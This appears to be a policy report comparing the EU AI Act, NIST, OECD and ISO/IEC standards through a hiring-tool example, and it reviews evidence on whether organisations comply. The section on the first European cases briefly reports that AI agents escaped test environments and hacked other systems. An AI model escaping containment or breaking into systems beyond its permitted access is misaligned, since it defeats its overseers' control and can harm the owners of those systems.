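The AI Act, the NIST framework and the OECD principles overlap to some extent on every attribute.

| Attribute | What all three ask for | Where they differ |
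|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Information on where data came from | The Act requires representative data for high-risk systems, NIST recommends them, and the OECD asks only for traceability |
| Dependability | A system that works properly throughout its life | Only the Act obliges providers to declare accuracy figures |
| Human-centred design | Respect for the rights and interests of people affected | NIST recommends consulting those people, while the Act leaves their part in design to voluntary codes |
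| Human oversight | A way for people to override or stop the system | Only the Act lists in detail what an overseer must be able to do |

The three texts overlap least on human-centred design, where they share a value but no procedure. An annex to CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, goes further. It recommends that providers consult, before design begins and again during testing, people who might be affected. To follow this advice, the screening firm would have to ask applicants as well as recruiters. But the annex is only guidance, so a provider could ignore it and still claim the presumption of conformity.

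### What crosswalks establish

A crosswalk is a table that pairs passages in one framework with passages in another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists several. One from January 2023 relates NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI to the OECD principles and the proposed AI Act. Another, from October 2023, covers AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI. A third, apparently credited to Microsoft, covers ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard.

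The crosswalk that NIST publishes for ISO/IEC 42001 has short entries that pair advice in the NIST framework with clauses in the ISO/IEC standard. For example, the NIST framework advises organisations to decide how much risk management they need based on how much risk they will tolerate. The crosswalk pairs both this advice and NIST's separate advice on transparent policies with the clauses on assessing and treating AI risks. If the screening firm already has a risk assessment for its ISO/IEC certificate, the crosswalk shows where it can reuse the document.

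The crosswalk does not show that the two texts are equally demanding, or that a company that meets one also meets the other. NIST says another crosswalk, with two ISO/IEC standards on AI life cycles and applications, highlights what independently developed documents have in common. A table built to show common ground will not reveal conflicts. Two passages on human oversight can share a row even if one requires a working stop button and the other a written policy. The AI Verify crosswalk may save a company paperwork in Singapore, but it is not evidence that the company's product would pass a test there.

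Some of the tables are also out of date. The one from January 2023 predates both the final AI Act and the OECD's 2024 revision, and the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk refers to that standard's final draft. NIST is now revising its own framework, which appears in every table.

European harmonised standards contain a crosswalk that has legal effect. In draft EN 18286, Annex ZA matches the standard's clauses to paragraphs of the AI Act. Once the Commission cites a standard, a provider that follows the listed clauses is presumed to conform to the matching paragraphs only. The draft's entry on risk management applies only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9.

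### Judging the organisation or judging the product

ISO/IEC 42001 is about how an organisation manages AI, whereas most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements concern the AI system itself. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry for the European edition, states that the standard helps an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives". It also covers the organisation's legal requirements and its obligations to interested parties.

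*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, an October 2024 paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), says that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. Wrongly rejecting an applicant might be a small risk to the screening firm, because the applicant is not a customer, but the applicant could miss out on a job. The paper concludes that ISO/IEC 42001 is "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act".

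ISO/IEC 42001 also has a clause on assessing an AI system's impact, so this contrast is slightly overstated. But an organisation using the standard still sets its own criteria for how much risk it will accept.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a similar reason for requesting a separate standard, namely that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires. For example, "quality" includes customers' expectations in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, but means compliance with the AI Act in the draft of EN 18286. If an employer were satisfied with a tool that misreads CVs, that satisfaction would count in the tool's favour under ISO 9001 but not under the draft.

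The two standards also give companies different amounts of choice. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company compares its measures with a list of controls and justifies any controls it leaves out. A harmonised standard cannot leave such choices to the provider, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* in the newsletter adamleonsmith.

CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but this does not give it presumption of conformity. NSAI's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the catalogue entry for the Irish edition, warns that only standards cited in the EU's Official Journal confer the presumption. It also depends on when a standard is cited. In July 2026, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), an announcement from Britain's standards body, BSI, described EN 18286 as providing presumption of conformity. Digital Policy Alert dates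 the legal effect to 14 October, so a firm that relied on the announcement in August would not yet have had the presumption.

EN 18286 is a process standard. Its presumption of conformity mainly covers the quality management system under Article 17, so following it does not show that the screening firm's data are representative or that recruiters catch errors. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it ties its procedures to the Act. The draft requires a provider to turn its chosen methods of compliance into concrete requirements for the AI system.

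There is a good case for process standards. No committee could choose one accuracy threshold that suits hiring, exam marking and border control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, points out that a risk management system helps providers work out what counts as "effective" oversight or "appropriate" statistical properties for a given product. JRC accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe oversight measures or accuracy thresholds for every system. Product tests also go out of date. If the screening firm tests its tool in March and the developer replaces the rented model in April, only a procedure for handling changes will prompt a new test.

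A company can follow every step of a process standard and still sell a bad product. Requiring both a process and evidence of its results can largely remove this conflict, and JRC recommends this combination for risk management. Standards need not prescribe particular safeguards, but they should set criteria for testing whether the safeguards work. The legal difference remains, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help the firm organise its evidence but cannot replace that evidence.

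### "Good data" in the EU, China and the United States

Article 10 of the AI Act focuses mainly on whether data represent the people concerned, while China's standard for generative AI mainly limits illegal and "unhealthy" content. The Chinese standard treats discrimination as a risk in the content of texts, rather than in the choice of whose texts to include.

Suppose a developer has two sets of CVs for fine-tuning a model. The unbalanced set contains nothing illegal, but only 2% of its applicants are over 55, compared with 12% of real applicants. The balanced set matches the ages of real applicants, but 8% of its CVs describe political activity that the Chinese standard would class as illegal. The table shows how each set would do if all three frameworks applied.

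| Data set | EU AI Act | Chinese standard | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | Hard to defend as sufficiently representative | Within the 5% limit | Depends on the threshold the company sets |
| Balanced | Representative by age | Over the 5% limit | Meets any reasonable threshold for age |

A developer can usually satisfy both sets of rules by removing the forbidden material and then checking who is left in the data. The rules conflict when the removal changes who is represented. If most of the deleted CVs came from people who had worked for campaign groups or minority religions, a model trained on the rest might judge such applicants less accurately. A European firm's tool built on that model would have the same problem.

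The American position is unsettled. When NIST follows the White House's instruction to remove references to diversity, it could also cut the passage on fairness, which lists unrepresentative samples as a source of bias. But in its passage on accuracy, NIST also asks for test sets that are "representative of conditions of expected use" and says organisations may report results separately for different segments of the data. The screening firm could therefore still justify including more older applicants in its tests on grounds of accuracy, even if NIST cut the passage on fairness.

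### Who has to provide the oversight

The AI Act splits oversight between the provider and the deployer, while Article 22 of the GDPR and the US memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI apply mainly to the organisation that uses the system. NIST makes it "the joint responsibility of all AI actors" to decide whether AI suits a task and how to use it responsibly.

Joint responsibility can mean that nobody deals with a problem. In the example of the recruiter who confirms 300 rankings a day, the firm can show that the override button works and the employer can show that the recruiter was trained, but neither has asked whether anyone can check that many rankings properly. The AI Act's division of duties leaves much the same gap, because it sets no limit on workload.

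Design can close this gap. JRC wants European standards to define how providers test the effectiveness of oversight, with human participants where necessary. If the firm found that recruiters stopped noticing planted errors after 60 rankings, it could set a limit of 60 a day in its instructions. Article 26 would then help applicants, because it requires the employer to follow those instructions. But a firm that states a limit of 60 may lose customers to a competitor that states none, unless the final standard makes every provider run the test.

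### When the attributes compete

Even within one framework, improving one attribute can make another worse. NIST says analysis can show how large a trade-off is but cannot settle it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. It asks organisations to resolve trade-offs transparently and in a way they can justify. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to find an "appropriate balance". JRC wants the European standards to set out such trade-offs explicitly. None of these texts ranks the four attributes, so the screening firm has to decide for itself and record its reasons.

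### Representative data against data minimisation

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, but representative testing often needs more data, especially about small groups. For instance, the firm's test set includes 40 people over 55 and needs about 385.

Much of this conflict disappears once the firm states its purpose. Minimisation limits data to what the purpose requires, and the extra records are necessary if the purpose is to check how the tool treats older people. The firm can also collect fewer records by sampling older applicants directly. A random sample would need about 3,200 applicants to include 385 over 55. If the firm instead added 345 applicants over 55 to the 2,000 applicants it already has, it could reach 385 with about 860 fewer people's records.

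Privacy and fairness do conflict when groups are very small. NIST warns that when data are sparse, privacy techniques can reduce accuracy and so affect decisions about fairness. Suppose the employer protects applicants by adding random noise to the number of errors in each group before giving the figures to the firm. If the noise adds three errors to a group of 1,960, the measured error rate rises by 0.15 percentage points. The same noise in a group of 40 raises it by 7.5 points, enough to hide discrimination or suggest it where there is none.

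Under Article 4a, an organisation that uses ethnicity or health data to correct bias must delete the data once the bias is corrected. If the developer replaces the rented model a month later, the firm may need the same kind of data to repeat the test. The Act gives privacy priority over retesting. The firm can reduce the problem by planning its tests around the developer's release dates, or by asking employers to run them on current applicants, but it cannot keep a permanent test set of sensitive data.

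### Dependability against vigilance

People find it harder to oversee a system as it becomes more dependable. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they regard people as slow or unreliable. They then leave people the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

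Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited both to monitoring automation and to taking over when it fails. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and it may require more skill than usual because automation tends to fail in unusual conditions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human help, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

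Another irony is that an operator cannot check each step of a decision that a computer makes faster, or by weighing more factors, than a person can. The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. A recruiter reading a fluent assessment of a CV is in the same position.

Because an employer can hold rejections for two days, the screening tool hardly raises the problem of sudden takeover, which a pilot may have only seconds to manage. The problems of attention and fading skill still apply.

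A better interface cannot remove this conflict, because it comes from the rarity of errors. As errors become rarer, a smaller share of the recruiter's flags are correct, even if the recruiter's skill stays the same. Practice can help. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. The recruiter could score twenty CVs each morning before seeing the tool's scores, which would also let the employer regularly compare the recruiter's scores with the tool's.

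When dependability and human oversight conflict, dependability should come first. Leaving errors in a recruitment tool to keep recruiters alert would be absurd, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats oversight as a backup for the Act's other requirements. The employer should then rely less on the recruiter's attention and more on random samples, alerts and appeals.

### Easy design against the effort of checking

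Human-centred design aims partly to save users time and effort, but oversight often needs steps that make people stop and think. If the tool required recruiters to open every CV and spend 30 seconds on it before confirming the score, 300 applicants would take an extra two and a half hours. Recruiters would probably complain, and the extra step would count as a fault in a usability test that measured speed.

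Part of this conflict disappears if the firm defines the recruiter's goal as choosing the right people and not just finishing the list, because a step that prevents mistakes then makes the tool more usable.

Better design can remove more of the conflict by making the check easier, for example by showing the original CV beside the extracted text. The firm could also require the 30-second check only where it is most useful. Checking the 40 applicants nearest the cut-off would take 20 minutes. Checking another 20, chosen at random from the bottom of the list, would add ten minutes and give the recruiter some chance of finding people whose scores were badly wrong.

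Some of the conflict remains, because checking takes time and employers buy the tool to save time. The AI Act requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how much delay an employer has to accept. NIST leaves the employer to decide how to balance oversight against speed. The employer can at least measure both by recording how many planted errors recruiters catch and how long they take, with and without the extra step.

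### One fault under two frameworks

Suppose the screening tool handles 10,000 CVs a month, and 600 of them have two columns. It misjudges 5% of the ordinary CVs and 20% of the two-column ones, so its overall accuracy is 94.1%, just above the firm's own target of 94%. The firm could add software that reads columns correctly, but this would take several weeks. Its managers assess the fault, note that it harms about 90 applicants a month who would be judged correctly if the tool read both layouts equally well, and decide to leave it.

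This decision could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 because the firm has identified the risk, considered its effect on people, compared it with the firm's own criteria and recorded who accepted it. An auditor might question the criteria, but the standard does not set a minimum accuracy for the tool.

From 2 December 2027, the same decision would be very hard to defend under the AI Act. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. A warning in the instructions about two-column CVs would not be enough when the firm knows of a practical fix.

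Both ISO/IEC 42001 and the draft of EN 18286 require a company to deal with a "nonconformity", meaning a failure to meet a requirement. CEN-CENELEC adapted the draft's clause from the ISO/IEC one, but the requirements behind the two clauses differ, so a company can reach opposite conclusions under them. Suppose an AI tool has met the company's own target but has probably failed a legal requirement. Under ISO/IEC 42001, there may be nothing to correct. Under the draft, the company has to find the cause of the failure and correct it.

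## Whether organisations do what the frameworks ask

The screening firm knew its tool misread two-column CVs, but customers and regulators would find out only if the firm told them or somebody checked. Most evidence on whether organisations follow the frameworks therefore comes from what they choose to publish. Auditors and journalists occasionally check the claims, and a few researchers have interviewed staff in confidence.

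### What model developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the developers of large AI models disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items, such as the size of the training data. A company earned one point for each item it disclosed in enough detail. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then respond.

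The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies did worst on the properties of training data, where they earned an average of 15% of the points.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of ability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
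| Outside parties hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The index covers little of human oversight, which is mostly the job of whoever uses the model. It does cover whether a company has a body that reviews models before release. Companies earned an average of 43% of the points for monitoring after release. Six companies, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, disclosed no system for numbering and retiring versions of their models. A small firm that rents one of these models could struggle to tell which version scored a given CV.

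The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall does not prove that companies became much more secretive, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 items, kept only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy used in training in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies that wrote their own reports also fell, from 14 to seven. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources.

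A high score shows openness rather than good practice. A company can check its data carefully but publish nothing about it, or earn a point by clearly describing a poor practice. Scores also depend on the effort companies put into responding, since they rose by almost ten points on average after companies responded to the first round.

Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice, in whole or in part, scored 11.2 points higher on average than the others. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the code, doubt that the code caused the difference, because it appeared midway through their work. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

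### What agent developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 concern safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries (56%).

They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had safety documents about the agent itself. For the rest, a buyer would have to rely on tests of the underlying model, which show little about what happens once the model can send emails or change records.

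Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others had none, although they run without supervision. Some business platforms let a customer stop all of its agents at once but not one at a time. If the screening tool ran as an agent on such a platform, a recruiter would have to stop every other agent as well to hold one batch of rejections.

Security and management certificates were more common than test results. HubSpot's Breeze agents have several compliance certificates, and an outside company has tried to break into the system, but HubSpot gives neither the method nor the results of that test. Safety information was scarcest for business agents, with 66% of entries empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

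An empty entry means the researchers found nothing, but the developer may still have done the work. Staufer and colleagues gave the 30 developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The researchers did not test the agents, so a documented stop button may not work well.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City regulates tools like the one in the running example. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias and the employer has notified candidates. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

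The required audit covers only differences in outcome by race and gender, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), so it would not reveal that a tool marked down applicants over 55. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and go on using the tool.

For the same study, student investigators looked at 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only when a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer whose recruiters confirm every ranking could conclude that the law does not apply, even if they have only 96 seconds per applicant. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt, uses no such tool or is ignoring the law.

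In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the department had found one instance of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, and that state auditors found 17 it had missed.

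Complaints were not a reliable alternative. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% went wrong, according to the website Employsome. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department also kept incomplete records, reviewed bias audits poorly and did little checking on its own initiative. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

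The 17 instances may involve fewer than 17 companies, and "possible" non-compliance may turn out to be lawful. The audit examined the regulator, not the hiring tools, so it cannot show whether any applicant suffered discrimination. It does show that when a regulator finds few violations, this is poor evidence that employers are complying. Rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain, so enforcing a law on hiring tools depends heavily on inspections.

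### US agencies and the April 2026 deadline

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, fail-safes and a way to appeal. They resemble the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but the OMB deadline has already passed.

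FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026 and compared the answers with the agencies' public lists of AI uses (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | What it said or listed |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance entries for 90 uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | One high-impact use, with all practices in place |
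| NASA | Said its one use had proper safeguards, but listed the independent review as incomplete |
| State | No information about appeals for either of its two remaining uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use as not high-impact; another did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled two uses as not high-impact |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No updated list and no reply |

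The deadline seems to have had some effect, since Veterans Affairs took four uses out of service. But the agencies reported on themselves, and NASA's entry shows that a spokesperson's assurance can differ from the agency's records. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up* reports that, before the deadline, an outside analysis of the Justice Department's list found that none of the FBI's high-impact systems in use had completed the required steps.

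Agencies can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a use is not high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses in the government's 2025 list and another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then exempted, or about one in five of the combined 555. Some exemptions look reasonable. The Energy Department's two were Microsoft Copilot products, which are general office tools. Outsiders can rarely judge the rest, because the published descriptions are usually one sentence long and agencies apply the label inconsistently, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*.

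Homeland Security published its update later. One of its high-impact systems went live on 11 June, and the department marked the appeal process for that system as not applicable. A critic quoted by FedScoop pointed out that the system could lead to someone being detained or stopped from travelling.

Official reviews have found similar weaknesses elsewhere. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the US tax agency uses AI for hundreds of purposes and had not assessed the risks of some of them. The Defense Department has had a responsible AI programme since 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the US Government Accountability Office found problems with staffing and co-operation between offices, and told the department to define who is responsible for what.

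### The first European cases

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models only four months ago, on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

The first known cases concern safety during testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

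An investigation would not establish that either company broke the law. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could lose without anyone deciding whether the safeguards were good enough. The companies had reported the incidents themselves, so these cases are no evidence about developers that don't report theirs. The cases will not help the screening firm much, since it mainly needs the developer's documentation and help with testing.

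### What staff say in confidence

Interviews can reveal practices that companies would not publish. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about how their organisations handle AI. Their employers ranged from a firm with fewer than 50 staff to companies with more than 100,000, and all used AI in their main business.

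Everyone reported problems with the accuracy or reliability of data. Eleven said documentation was hard to keep up to date. Staff sometimes had to track down the people who had collected the data to learn what a field meant, and some models failed because their builders had guessed its meaning wrong. Four worried about data sellers who misrepresent people's consent. Buyers could not check whether a seller had mixed records collected with and without consent.

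Ten participants wanted responsibilities to be defined more clearly. Departments tended to see compliance as paperwork that somebody else should do. Several participants held the provider of an AI system accountable for the whole system, while others thought responsibility became unclear when several companies had built the parts. The AI Act gives the main responsibility to the provider, but participants were unsure what the Act meant in practice.

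Ten participants also said that they had to take other companies' compliance on trust, and that even a site visit would not prove it. The screening firm is in the same position with the developer of its model. Participants did not fully trust certificates, because some staff received bonuses when their systems passed, and some auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report.

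Participants described informal tests for bias that depended on one interested employee. A senior data analyst said that when a model's fairness conflicted with its profitability, analysts presented the options to senior managers, who chose mainly on profit.

These accounts explain how requirements get lost inside a company, but they cannot show how common the problems are. A problem raised by ten of 15 interviewees does not necessarily affect two-thirds of companies. The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks and interviewed no machine-learning engineers.

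A much larger survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which Staufer and colleagues cite, found that 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents in mid-2025. This figure does not show how many of those companies test or supervise their agents. Staufer and colleagues warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest.

### Why organisations fall short

Limited resources are an obstacle, particularly for small firms. Six of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed said their organisations lacked the time or resources to test for bias. But limited resources do not explain why the richest developers disclose so little. Writer and AI21 Labs, which are far smaller than Google, scored 72 and 66 on the transparency index, while Google scored 41. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for this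 information because they take on some of the model's risks. If so, employers could get screening firms to disclose more by questioning them more closely before buying.

Missing standards are also part of the problem. Eleven of the 15 interviewees said they lacked standards specific to trustworthy AI, and most of the European standards are unfinished. However, New York employers fell short even though they had a prescribed audit. US agencies also fell short, although they had a fixed list of practices and a year's notice, and had worked with a similar list since March 2024. Finished standards will help firms that want to comply, but probably won't persuade the others.

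Some requirements fit general-purpose models and agents badly. The company that builds an agent often controls neither the model inside it nor how customers use it, so no single party can test the whole system. An appeal process also makes little sense for a tool that searches old documents. These reasons hardly excuse the screening firm, because its tool has one purpose and affects identifiable people who could appeal.

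Weak enforcement best explains the failures to meet legal duties. In New York the regulator did little checking, and in Washington the agencies assessed themselves. Participants in the interview study said companies often treat fines as an acceptable cost of business, and some thought making them stop the activity would work better. The Veterans Affairs case gives this idea limited support, since the penalty there was having to stop using the system.

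Enforcement also needs clear rules on who is covered. Both American rules let organisations decide whether their own systems are covered. The AI Act lets providers argue that some systems with uses listed in Annex III are not high-risk, unless those systems profile individuals. A tool that scores applicants from their CVs does profile them, so the screening firm should not be able to use this exemption.

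### Do organisations that follow a framework have fewer failures?

None of the studies above answers this question, because none compared failures at organisations that follow a framework with failures at similar organisations that do not.

Public statistics cannot show whether organisations do what the frameworks ask. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, but the number could have risen because AI became more dangerous, more people used it or more people reported problems. The responsible AI chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability do not exist.

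Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny changes what companies publish. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about doing so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the index. However, the two groups of companies differ, and nobody measured whether the models became harder to steal.

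Researchers could test hiring tools directly by sending the same CVs, some in two columns and some from older applicants, to tools from firms that follow a framework and from firms that do not. Firms that adopt a framework voluntarily are probably more careful anyway, so a lower error rate would not prove that the framework caused it. Comparing tools launched shortly before and after the European requirements start on 2 December 2027 would be somewhat better, although firms that expect to fail the requirements have a reason to launch early.

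The study would also have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 CVs in each group, even if every error were independent. Errors by one tool often share a cause, such as a fault in its text extraction, so the study would need many tools as well as many CVs.
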